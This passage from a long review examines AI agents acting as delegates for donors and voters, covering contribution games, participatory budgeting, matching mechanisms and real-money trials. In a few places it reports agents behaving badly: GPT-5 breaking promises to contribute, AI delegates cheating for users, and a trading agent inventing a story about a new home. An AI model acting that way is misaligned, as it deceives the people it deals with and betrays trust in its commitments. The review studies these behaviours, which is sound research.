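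With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and unconditional cooperation with the model. These strategies look the same until a partner defects, and the model rarely defected first, so the data can't separate them well. The sessions in which people chatted with the model took place in a different university's laboratory from the other sessions, so differences between the two groups of students may have affected both comparisons.

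### Delegation and honesty

People sometimes use delegates to avoid responsibility. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could appoint someone else to decide how much to give on their behalf. They tended to choose whoever gave the least, and giving fell. In a later experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, the possibility of punishment restored fair outcomes to about their level without delegation.

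Han and colleagues report that experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, found that delegating to AI increased dishonest behavior. People preferred agents that would cheat for them without being openly asked. The finding extended to language models, which tend to do what users ask.

The collective-risk experiments may have come out differently partly because their programs were explicit. A participant who wanted to free-ride had to select a program that gave nothing, or enter the zeros. People can give a language model vaguer instructions. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-5 to maximize its payout, it broke essentially every promise to contribute that it could gain by breaking. A donor who gave the same instruction could benefit from broken promises without having asked for any.

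### From a wish to an instruction to a donation

An agent's contribution can go wrong because the principal's instruction doesn't express what they want, or because the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

The fixed programs in the collective-risk experiments could fail only in the first way, because they followed their rules exactly. Most of the people who wrote them apparently wanted to reach the target, but under one set of rules about half of their groups missed it. How well a rule works also depends on what the other players wrote, which nobody could know in advance.

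A language model can also fail by not following a clear instruction. Huynh and colleagues told Grok 4.20 that only its own final payoff mattered, and it still gave away nearly everything when giving achieved nothing.

Replacing fixed programs with language models may let people express their intentions more fully, but it may also leave more for the agent to interpret. A donor can write "pay my share, but stop if the project already has enough money", which they couldn't specify with five numbers. The model then has to decide what a fair share is and how much money is enough. Zhu and colleagues mention two studies, by Imas and colleagues and by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their own. If such a negotiation goes badly, researchers can't tell from the outcome alone whether the prompt or the model was the cause.

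In a funding round, researchers could test whether an agent departs from its donor's wishes because of the instruction or because of how the agent applies it. They could ask donors to divide money among some projects themselves before writing an instruction, then have other people apply the instruction to the same projects. If those people's choices differed from the donor's, the problem would be in the instruction. If their choices matched the donor's but the agent's did not, the problem would be in the agent.

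### Whether to delegate

The case for delegation is strongest when people would otherwise do nothing or do badly. An agent can act for people who are away or too busy, and researchers have also modeled this for absent voters. It can stick to a plan when the person it acts for would be tempted to give up. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add that AI advice can reach people who can't afford an expert and show them options they wouldn't have considered.

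Delegation spread the burden less equally in both collective-risk experiments, because agents kept to their rules even when some members gave far more than others. In the first experiment, groups succeeded more often with agents, but most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Those who had programmed their own agent were more willing to delegate again.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are mainly concerned about people handing over their judgment. They reserve the term "AI delegation" for when someone adopts an AI's recommendation in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. By that definition, a donor who asks a model to pick the best causes and accepts its list has delegated, but a person who programs a contribution rule has not, because the judgment is still theirs.

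Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that delegating decisions to AI could weaken people's ability to decide for themselves and spread values that developers, not users, have chosen. Delegation could also make decisions more alike. When a thousand donors misjudge a project independently, many of their errors cancel out, but if they all rely on one model, they may all make the same error, and a project the model overlooks could lose its funding. The effect would depend on how similar the models are, how much donors' instructions vary and how often donors follow the advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most existing studies measure whether people consult AI or intend to, and don't show that people delegate decisions to it.

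Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent announces its move and carries it out unless the principal objects within a set time. In a funding round, this would let donors catch mistakes such as a missing coin. It would also let them withdraw after seeing how little others had given, so they would lose some of the benefit of committing in advance.

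## How language models vote on public budgets

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside some money and lets residents vote on which projects it pays for. A language model could fill in the ballot for a resident who is too busy to vote. Researchers can test such a delegate by comparing its ballot with the one the person cast, a comparison most public goods games don't allow. Models have reproduced individual voters' ballots poorly, but the combined result of many model ballots has sometimes come much closer to the human result.

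### From ballots to funded projects

Voters receive a list of projects with their costs. Depending on the ballot format, they approve any number of projects, approve a fixed number, rank their favorites or divide points among the projects. An aggregation rule then turns the ballots into a list of funded projects that fits the budget.

The standard rule, called utilitarian greedy, funds the project with the most votes, then the next most popular one that fits within the remaining budget, and so on. A majority with similar tastes can therefore decide how to spend the whole budget. The method of equal shares instead nominally gives each voter an equal part of the budget. It funds a project only if the voters who approved it can cover its cost from their shares.

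Suppose 10 residents vote on a budget of $100. Two road repairs cost $40 each, and a park costs $30. Six residents approve both repairs, and the other four approve the park. The greedy rule funds both repairs, which leaves too little for the park. Under equal shares, the six road supporters have $60 between them, enough for one repair, and the four park supporters have $40, enough for the park.

The next table shows what happens if delegates cast wrong ballots for some road supporters and approve the park instead.

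| Ballots | Greedy rule funds | Equal shares funds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 6 for the roads, 4 for the park | Both repairs | One repair and the park |
| Two wrong: 4 for the roads, 6 for the park | One repair and the park | One repair and the park |
| Three wrong: 3 for the roads, 7 for the park | One repair and the park | The park |

Two wrong ballots change the outcome under the greedy rule but not under equal shares. A third leaves the remaining road supporters with $30, too little for a repair. Equal shares can produce the same outcome despite some wrong ballots, but only while a project's recorded supporters can still pay for it.

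### Copies of 180 student voters

In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang, Dailisan and colleagues compared model ballots with the ballots of 180 university students who had voted on 24 projects for Zurich in an online experiment. The budget was 60,000 Swiss francs, and each project cost 5,000 or 10,000. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, both long superseded, fill in 180 ballots in each condition. The basic prompt described the voter only as a university student. Other prompts added a persona drawn from one student's survey answers, such as district, preferred kinds of project and concern about cost.

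| Measure | Students | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects approved, with no limit | 2 to 24 | Median of 5 | Most often about 7 |
| Agreement between ballot formats | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the students' overall ranking, no persona | – | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| The same, with personas | – | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Overlap with individual students' ballots, no persona | – | 0.18 | 0.14 |
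| The same, with personas | – | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The agreement figures are Kendall's tau values, which are 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A value of 0.39 means about 70 percent of project pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Each overlap figure is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one.

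Two ballots that each pick five of 24 projects at random would have an average overlap of about 0.13. Llama 2 without a persona was therefore hardly better than chance at matching a student's ballot. Even GPT-4 with a persona typically agreed with the student on only two or three of the five projects.

Llama 2 tended to vote for cheaper projects, while the students mostly voted for expensive ones. Yang and colleagues count attention to cost as an advantage of the models, but this is doubtful because an expensive project may also do more good, and a voter who must choose exactly five projects saves nothing by choosing cheap ones.

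Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favored transport projects, especially for cycling, and Llama 2 favored projects for children. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 relied on a stereotype of what students want. Personas reduced this bias, but GPT-4 then gave more votes to the voter's own district and favorite kind of project than the students did. The students gave those projects nearly half of their votes and may have cast the rest with other residents' needs in mind.

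GPT-4's ballots were also too alike. At a temperature of 1, two of its ballots typically shared three or four of their five projects. Raising the temperature to 1.5 cut this to two or three and lowered the agreement with the students' overall ranking only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37. But random variation doesn't reproduce the differences between people, such as those between a cyclist and a bus rider.

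The order of the list also mattered. When the researchers reversed it, Llama 2's new ranking had a correlation (tau) of −0.2 with its old one. GPT-4 was less affected by the reversed list, but reversing only the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. The models gave convincing reasons for their votes in every version, so a resident who checked only their own ballot probably wouldn't have noticed the problem. The researchers had no data on how list order affected the students. The models' ballots did not get closer to the students' when the models wrote about the voter's interests before seeing the projects.

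### Standing in for people likely to abstain

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, used a 2023 budget vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, which counted the ballots with the method of equal shares. They gave six language models the voters' survey answers on demographics, politics, preferred kinds of project and what makes a good result. They measured the similarity of two ballots or two results by counting how many head-to-head comparisons between projects came out the same way in both.

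The models' ballots were only 5.7 percent similar to the voters' own in the actual vote and 28 percent similar in a hypothetical vote held beforehand. In US national elections, where the model chose between two options, similarity was 84.5 percent. The overall results of the budget votes were much more similar than the individual ballots, averaging 69.9 percent under equal shares and Phragmén's rule. The researchers report that this was 31.6 percent higher than under the greedy rule. Phragmén's rule is a method related to equal shares in which voters' shares build up gradually and a project wins once its supporters can pay for it.

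Part of that advantage arises because equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects, and longer lists of winners overlap more easily. When the researchers compared only as many winners as the greedy rule had funded, the advantage shrank to 22.8 percent. The results of equal shares also depend less on the exact set of ballots. With 80 percent of Aarau's voters missing, 84 percent of the winners were still the same. If most ballots can be removed with little effect, many bad ones can also have little effect, so the high similarity is partly due to the rule rather than the quality of the models' ballots.

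Majumdar and colleagues then tested whether models could stand in for absent voters. They used the surveys to identify people likely to abstain because of low political engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions. The low-engagement group contained 126 of the 252 voters. The researchers removed these voters' ballots, which changed the outcome, and had GPT-3.5 replace up to 94 of them. Under equal shares, this restored up to 50 percent more of the lost similarity than the same procedure did for randomly chosen voters.

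Across the groups of likely abstainers, model ballots restored an average of 1.7 projects that would have wrongly lost funding and removed 1 that would have wrongly won it. Equal shares and Phragmén's rule recovered only 7.5 percent more than the greedy rule, so the choice of rule mattered less here than when models replaced everyone.

All of these "abstainers" had voted, so the researchers had ballots to compare. People who don't vote may want different things, and they are unlikely to have filled in the surveys the models relied on. Leaving out the answers about project preferences reduced similarity by 18.1 percent, more than leaving out any other kind of information. A conventional neural network trained on the same survey answers predicted the ballots slightly better than the language models.

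### Predicting choices from other information

A delegate trained on a person's earlier choices might do better than one that relies on a survey profile. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, worked towards this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 participants had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education, location and political orientation.

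Llama 2 7B predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4 percent. Guessing would get half right. The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When one of Lula's proposals was paired with one that wasn't in his program, the rule predicted 71 percent of left-wing participants' choices, and every model predicted at least 80 percent. The models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons of this kind.

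A model could beat this baseline without distinguishing between individual voters. The participants in both halves chose among the same 67 proposals, so a model could learn which ones were popular and predict that everybody would choose those. A tougher baseline would make the same prediction without using any personal details. When Gudiño and colleagues estimated the whole group's preferences, changing which personal details the models received made little difference, which suggests that popularity explains much of the accuracy.

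GPT-3.5 was also trained on some of each participant's choices and used to predict that person's other choices, which is closer to a personal delegate. This improved the estimate of the group's preferences more than adding predictions for new people did. But the comparison was only for the group, so it doesn't show how often such a delegate would make the same choice as the person it represents.

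Model predictions improved the group estimates most when there was little data. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the full group. Adding model predictions for about 50 more people raised this to roughly 75 percent. A city could use this method with a small sample to estimate what residents want, even if the predictions for individuals were too unreliable to count as votes.

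Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, had language models choose projects for the whole community rather than cast individual ballots. They used 24 budget votes held on Amazon's online job platform Mechanical Turk, with about 75 voters each. The models saw the actual ballots, descriptions of those ballots in ordinary language, or only the voters' age, sex and education. The researchers scored each choice of projects by how much voter approval it won, relative to the choice made by a greedy algorithm that had the ballots.

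Average scores were 67 percent with the ballots, 70 percent with the descriptions and 68 percent with only the personal details. Damle and Faltings conclude that the models can infer what a community wants. The scores could equally mean that the models made poor use of the ballots, since the simple algorithm used for comparison did much better. Qwen 2.5 72B had the best result with ballots, scoring 90 percent, compared with 82 percent without them under the same instructions. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the real ballots, so they were probably clearer than what residents would write. Depending on the information supplied, 20 to 28 percent of the models' answers were unusable because they exceeded the budget or broke another rule.

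### Whether model voters misreport preferences

A delegate that knows exactly what its principal wants may still get a better result by casting a ballot that misstates those preferences. Suppose three people each vote for a park, a library or a bus shelter, and a tie goes to the park first and then to the library. One person votes for the park and another for the library. The third likes the shelter best, then the library, then the park. If the third person votes for the shelter, all three projects tie and the park wins. If that person votes for the library instead, the library wins with two votes. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any deterministic rule that picks one winner from three or more options will sometimes give a voter a reason to misstate their preferences, unless some option can never win or one voter dictates the result.

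*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models find opportunities to gain from a dishonest ballot. It has 600 small elections, each with five voters, three to five options and one of five voting rules. The model sees its assigned preferences and everybody else's ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, up to 120 of them, and records which would give the model a better winner than an honest ballot would. In half of the elections, no dishonest ballot helps, so the benchmark can distinguish a model that votes honestly from one that tries to manipulate the vote and miscalculates.

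The benchmark compares four prompts: an instruction to vote according to true preferences, an instruction to obtain the best possible winner, a reminder that honesty matters in collective decisions, and a prompt that addresses the model as an expert on voting. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues expect the second prompt to produce more successful manipulation than the first. They have published the design but no results for any language model. They calculated that random ballots would produce a profitable misreport in 22 percent of the elections that allow one, so a model would have to beat that figure to show any strategic skill.

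Evidence from actual models comes from a different kind of mechanism. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies matching in the sense of pairing partners, such as students with schools, rather than matching donations. Five agents on one side submitted rankings of five partners on the other, and a procedure used these rankings to pair them. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 without reasoning or on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they knew everybody's preferences.

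Under deferred acceptance, students apply to their favorite school, which provisionally holds its preferred applicant and rejects the others. Rejected students apply to their next choice and can still displace somebody there, so a student loses nothing by ranking schools honestly. Under the Boston mechanism, each acceptance is immediately final, so a student who honestly lists a popular school first and is rejected may find the second choice already full. A student can therefore sometimes do better by listing a safer school first.

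The models mostly told the truth when it was the best strategy. Under deferred acceptance, they reported their true rankings 95 percent of the time in two sets of preferences where people did so about 55 percent of the time. When agents chose partners one at a time in a random order, which also rewards honesty, the models were honest 99 to 100 percent of the time. Under the Boston mechanism, they often misreported their rankings, and those that did tended to get better partners.

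The agents did not always behave as theory predicts. Gemini was honest only about 70 to 90 percent of the time under a trading procedure where honesty is also the best strategy. Agents were less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described school or nursery places, though the underlying problem was the same. Some agents also named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues take this as a sign that the models drew on published theory, so they might be less reliable under an unfamiliar rule.

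Budget votes can reward misreporting too. In the example of the $100 budget under equal shares, one of the six road supporters might also want a $10 bench that nobody else approves. With an honest ballot, this voter pays $6.67 towards the repair and can't afford the bench. The voter can free-ride by leaving the repair off the ballot, so that the other five pay for it and the voter's full $10 goes to the bench. The matching experiment suggests that a delegate might find this strategy if it were given the other ballots, but a city doesn't normally reveal them before the vote closes.

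### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The contribution experiments measure how much a model gives, while budget votes show where it would send the money and how far that choice departs from its principal's wishes. Whether these departures matter to the community depends on how they are distributed across delegates.

Suppose 1,000 residents choose between a library and a swimming pool, and 550 prefer the library. If each delegate independently gets its resident's choice wrong one time in five, about 110 library votes will go to the pool and about 90 pool votes will go to the library. The library should still win with about 530 votes, and the pool would win only about one time in a hundred.

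Now suppose that all the delegates run on one model that is biased towards pools. It miscasts a fifth of the library supporters' ballots and none of the pool supporters'. Only 110 ballots are wrong, fewer than before, but the pool wins by 560 to 440 even though most voters support the library.

The voting studies contain signs that a model's errors could shift many ballots in the same direction, as GPT-4's preference for cycling projects and Llama 2's preference for children's projects would each have done. The models trained on Brazilian data predicted the choices of left-wing and college-educated participants more accurately than those of others, so delegates like these would represent other groups less well. Han and colleagues point out that existing models of mixed human and AI populations typically assume that artificial agents act independently, although agents that belong to the same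 company may not.

A proportional rule such as equal shares lets a minority fund its own projects only if its delegates report its wishes correctly. If they all make the same mistake, the minority's votes and money go to the wrong project. If agents also donate on people's behalf, the habits seen in the contribution games could affect how much thousands of people give, while shared errors about their wishes could affect which projects receive the money. Under quadratic funding, shared errors could also redirect the matching money.

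## What agents have done with real money

Token games and simulated ballots don't show what an agent would do with real money. A few projects have let agents spend, trade or raise real money, though people often approved or made the payments themselves. The sums were small, and no project compared its agents with people who had the same money and task. The organizers reported on their own projects. Such reports can show what an agent can do, but not how often it would do it.

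### A gift of five dollars

In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm offered eleven agents a $5 prepaid card. They wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous computer science, but the card and the donations were real. They told each agent that the money was a thank-you gift it could use however it wanted on the internet, and asked it to spend the money and explain its choice. The prompt didn't mention charity.

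| Agent | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | Refused, citing security and a lack of personal desires |
| Claude.ai chat | Claude | Refused, because the money belonged to the researchers |
| Claude.ai Chrome extension | Claude | Refused, citing a rule against entering card details |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 | Refused, as an AI that can't accept gifts or make purchases |
| Codex CLI | GPT 5.1 | Refused and advised freezing the card |
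| OpenCode | Grok 4.1 | Refused and offered help with software |
| OpenCode | Minimax 2.5 | Refused and called the offer fraud |
| ChatGPT browser agent, incognito | GPT | Accepted, then stalled |
| Codex CLI | GPT 5.3 | Chose the Wikimedia Foundation, but a person had to pay |
| ChatGPT browser agent, with memory | GPT | Gave to the Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| ChatGPT browser agent, without memory | GPT | Gave to Médecins Sans Frontières |

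The paper gives the number of donations the agents made on their own as two in one place and one in another. The agent that chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filled in the form and then asked whether to press the button, and a researcher said yes. Codex proposed a donation to Wikimedia, got approval and then explained that it couldn't make payments, so the researchers spent 15 minutes making the donation themselves. At most one of the three donations, the one to Médecins Sans Frontières, therefore went through without a person's approval.

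The refusals probably reflect the products' rules and tools more than any attitude to giving. A stranger's message containing a card number also looks like fraud. Claude Code was also suspicious because the researchers had started it in the folder that held their draft paper, and it guessed that it was part of an experiment. Cesarano and colleagues point out that Anthropic, which develops Claude, has let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, buying stock and setting prices. A donor's delegate would run in software built for payments, so the seven refusals out of eleven are a poor guide to how often it would refuse.

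The three agents that donated gave away all their money, while no model in Li and Shirado's dictator game gave more than half on average. But players in that game could keep whatever they didn't give, whereas these agents had been asked to spend the money. A donation is also easy to justify, and it is one of the few things that $5 buys online without a delivery. Most importantly, the $5 was a gift that the researchers didn't expect back. Donating it cost nobody their savings, so the choice is weak evidence of how an agent would treat a principal's money.

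Three donors is also a very small sample. Even if agents that accepted such a gift donated it to charity only 37 percent of the time, all three would do so about one time in twenty. The agents that accepted the card all ran on OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated in every first round of Affonso's games, refused it.

The only planned difference between the two ChatGPT donations was whether the account had memory. The account with memory belonged to a security researcher, and the agent gave his profession as its reason for choosing a digital rights group. Without memory, it chose a general humanitarian charity. Each condition had only one run, so the different choices could be chance, but the stated reason suggests that the agent used what it knew about him. The researchers describe this as flattery, since they had told the agent that the money was its own. The same tendency to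 follow a user's interests would be useful in an agent acting on that user's behalf.

### Trading for 69 employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is better evidence about delegation, because the agents acted for particular people and could sell their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered for a second-hand market. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate, and their answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic later gave the employee a gift card for $100, plus what the agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent.

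The agents then posted offers and haggled in Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. People returned only at the end, to exchange the goods. The agents controlled what their principals gained or lost but never handled a payment, since Anthropic settled the accounts.

One employee told her Claude agent that it could buy itself something for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller brought them in, and Anthropic keeps them in the office. Claude may have accepted this gift but refused one in the Stockholm experiment because here it didn't have to handle card details and only had to agree on a price in a chat.

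Anthropic ran four copies of the market and didn't reveal which one would count until participants had completed a survey. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. In these mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20.

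Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time. Nobody lost money through a weaker agent, because the market whose deals counted used only Opus.

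Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether its items sold or on what it paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. A specific number in the instructions seems to have mattered more than the tone. If the same is true of donations, a donor who writes "give $50" may have more control over the amount than one who writes "be generous".

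Short instructions also left out relevant details. One agent bought the man it represented the same snowboard he already owned. Another, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog, invented a story about having just moved into a new home. A poor choice of charity would be harder to notice than a duplicate snowboard, because a donor receives nothing to inspect.

Most participants said they would take part again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they traded with colleagues using money from their employer. The experiment had no market in which people negotiated for themselves, so it can't show whether the agents did better or worse than the people they represented would have.

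### Agents that pay campaigns directly

Anyone can post an appeal for money on the platform zooidfund. Donors use their own agents to assess the appeals, choose which to fund, and send the money. Alex Novikau, a humanitarian worker, built zooidfund to test whether AI can help donors find people in need outside their usual networks.

ClawHub's *zooidfund*, the platform's operating guide in a directory of add-ons for AI agents, describes how an agent donates. The agent searches the campaigns and requests payment details for one of them. It then sends USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from its own wallet directly to the person who created the campaign. After the agent reports the transaction, zooidfund checks it against the public payment record and publishes the amount and the agent's reasons. Nobody has verified the campaign's claims, and there are no refunds.

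People who appeal for money can upload medical records, photographs and other evidence. To protect these files from mass copying, zooidfund opened them only to agents that had donated at least $10 in the previous 30 days, and charged one cent per request. A new agent therefore had to make its first donations without seeing the evidence. Novikau later lowered the threshold to $1, which reduces the amount an agent must give before seeing the evidence but also makes the files easier to obtain.

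The donor decides how much freedom the agent has. In the guide's manual mode, the agent proposes a donation and waits for approval. For autonomous use, the guide suggests a weekly instruction to give $50 if a campaign fits the agent's mission and the evidence supports it. Otherwise the agent should give nothing, an option that a request to "please spend it" does not offer. The guide also recommends a separate wallet, which limits the loss from a mistake to what the donor put in.

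Zooidfund has produced little evidence about donors in general. In its early months, Novikau himself ran the only two active donor agents, and he kept improving their ability to judge campaigns and resist manipulation. ClawHub's guide doesn't give a donation total or a failure count. It lists possible technical problems, such as payment from an unregistered wallet, and warns that agents will sometimes pay dishonest campaigns. Anyone could add up the donations in the public feed, but the feed can't show how many went to people who had made up their stories.

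Novikau has since written that he sees several groups that might benefit from the platform but no clear demand for it. He also worries that AI assessment may favor people with the best digital records. A family with scanned hospital letters might receive money ahead of a needier one without them. If many donors' agents shared this bias, their errors would add up, as they can in budget votes.

Some charities keep the donor in control of the payment. According to Transforming Cleft's *donation guide for AI agents* (2026), an agent can research the charity and draft a donation, which the donor then authorizes. The guide doesn't record any donations made this way.

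### Raising money and giving it

Two charity drives by agents brought in more money than the five-dollar experiment, but they measure something else. Both took place in AI Village, a project run by the organization AI Digest, where several agents with their own computers work together towards a goal while the public watches. In 2025 and 2026, the goal was to choose a charity and raise as much as possible for it.

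Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first drive, in which four agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Human visitors could talk to the agents, which both helped and distracted them. One visitor had to point out that an agent was sending a thank-you message to an email address it had made up.

More capable models raised only $510 from 17 donors in 2026, according to a summary written by Claude in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). The agents still had human help, as a supporter tested their campaign material and suggested improvements, and the organizers had to approve unsolicited messages. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to weaker public interest, partly because visitors could no longer join the chat.

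Every dollar came from people who chose to donate, not from the agents or their principals, so the totals depend on publicity and on how many people were watching. The fall from about $2,000 to $510 therefore doesn't mean that newer models are less generous.

### Agents in quadratic funding rounds

No quadratic funding platform appears to have published a record of donations or votes by language-model agents acting for individual donors. But AI systems have helped decide where money went in a few rounds.

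The closest case is a pilot round that the donation platform Giveth ran in September and October 2025, with a $40,000 matching pool. According to Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025), donors chose how much to give and to which "Cause", a bundle of 5 to 50 projects. An AI agent then periodically divided the pooled donations among the projects it judged most active and effective. All donors to a Cause shared one agent, so it couldn't follow each donor's separate wishes.

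Gitcoin, known for its quadratic funding rounds, tried a form of AI representation in its GG23 round. The project *DeepGov* created three AI "politicians" with different values, such as efficiency or equality, to read project descriptions and propose how to divide the money. In *DeepGov Phase 3*, people voted for the AI candidate they preferred, rather than having an AI delegate vote on their behalf. Gitcoin's *GG23 — AI ImpactQF & Regen Coordination* reports that $6,000 was allocated through DeepGov partnerships, alongside $90,000 in matching funds.

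Deep Funding, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin backed with $250,000, uses competing AI models to estimate how much credit each software project deserves for the work that depends on it. A human jury checks a random sample of the estimates. The models do not act as personal delegates for anyone in the scheme. The first competition set aside $170,000 for the projects and $80,000 for the best models.

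Gitcoin's writing discusses agents acting for individual donors as a possibility. Owocki (2026), in *AI Agents and Public Goods*, reports no case of an agent donating in a round for an individual, but he argues that an agent could "in principle" evaluate a grant proposal and vote on it without human help. In his sketch of funding in 2027 and 2028, agents do routine evaluation while people handle appeals and overall strategy. He also warns that agents could create large numbers of convincing fake identities, which is a particular danger when a matching rule rewards projects for having many donors.

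Gitcoin's own rounds may not provide one. MathildaDV (2026), in *Gitcoin DAO*, announces the end of Gitcoin Grants, the program that ran them, and the launch of a new funding initiative.

Agents may have donated in a round without anyone knowing, because platforms record the wallet or card used but don't record who chose the project. In the five-dollar experiment, the agent entered a researcher's name on the donation form, so the charity would have had no obvious way to tell that ChatGPT had picked it. Platforms that want to study delegates would have to ask donors whether they use one. Delegates' choices could matter for much more than the donors' own money because of matching funds. In the GG23 round, 579 donors gave $10,817, and each dollar came with about $8 in matching funds.

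## A calculation of what AI donors would do to a quadratic funding round

With no experiments on quadratic funding to go by, one can still calculate what would happen if delegates behaved in a round as they do in the contribution games. The figures below are arithmetic and don't describe the behavior of any real model, except where they are findings from a named study.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project with n donors should receive

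F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the donors' contributions. A matching pool pays the difference between F and what the donors gave. If one person gives $25, the project receives $25 and no match. If 25 people give $1 each, it receives 25², or $625, of which $600 is the match. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, points out that the match is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair of $1 donors adds $2, and 25 donors form 300 pairs. The match therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of donors.

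### Four donors and one project

Suppose four people each value a project at 6√F dollars when it has F dollars of funding, and an outside funder pays the match. Since √F is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, a person who gives c dollars gets 6√c dollars of added value. A $1 gift therefore leaves the giver $5 better off, a $4 gift $8, a $9 gift $9, and a $16 gift $8. Each person does best by giving $9, whatever the others give.

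If all four give $9, the project receives $144, and the funder pays $108 of it. The project is then worth $288 to the four people together. Subtracting its full $144 cost, including the match, leaves a surplus of $144. This is the largest possible surplus, because the next dollar of funding would be worth 25 cents to each person, or exactly $1 to the group, which is what it would cost. Buterin and colleagues prove that the rule leads to the best funding level whenever donors are selfish and each gets less from every further dollar of funding.

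Without a match, selfish donors would stop once the project had $9 in total, because the next dollar would return less than a dollar to the person who gave it. The surplus would be $63.

### Delegates that give too little or too much

The next table shows what happens when delegates give other amounts. All figures are in dollars.

| What the delegates do | F | Match | Net gain to each principal | Surplus |
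|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 9 | 144 | 108 | 63 | 144 |
| One gives 0, three give 9 | 81 | 54 | 54 for the one, 45 for the others | 135 |
| All give 20 | 320 | 240 | 87.3 | 109.3 |
| All give 144 | 2,304 | 1,728 | 144 | −1,152 |

Giving nothing is the dominant strategy in a standard public goods game, but here it lowers the principal's own gain from $63 to $54. Reasoning models often kept their points when the prompt gave no goal, and an agent that did so here by repeating the textbook answer would hurt its principal. This example could be used to test whether a donating agent repeats that answer or works out the payoffs from this rule, in which case it would give $9.

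A delegate that gives $20 out of habit makes a smaller mistake, which loses its principal about $2 if the other delegates give $9. But if all four delegates give $20, every principal gains, because the funder pays $132 more than when all four give $9. The surplus drops to $109 because the extra funding is worth less to the four people than it costs.

In the last row of the table, each delegate tries to maximize the total benefit to the four principals but ignores the cost to the funder. Each dollar of benefit then counts four times, and the best gift rises to $144. The project receives $2,304 but is worth only $1,152. Long and Teplica told some of their players to prioritize collective welfare, which in an ordinary public goods game is an instruction to give more. In this quadratic funding round, a model following the same instruction would give $9 if it counted the funder's money as part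 of that welfare, and $144 if it didn't.

Human donors can cause the same problem. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that quadratic funding overshoots the best funding level when donors also care about one another's benefit. The rule already corrects for selfishness, so generous donors, whether people or AI delegates, correct for it a second time. In the four-person example, if each donor counts every other person's benefit at a quarter of its value, each gives about $27.56, the project receives $441, and the surplus falls to $63, as low as it would be with selfish donors and no match.

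### A hundred delegates with the same favorite

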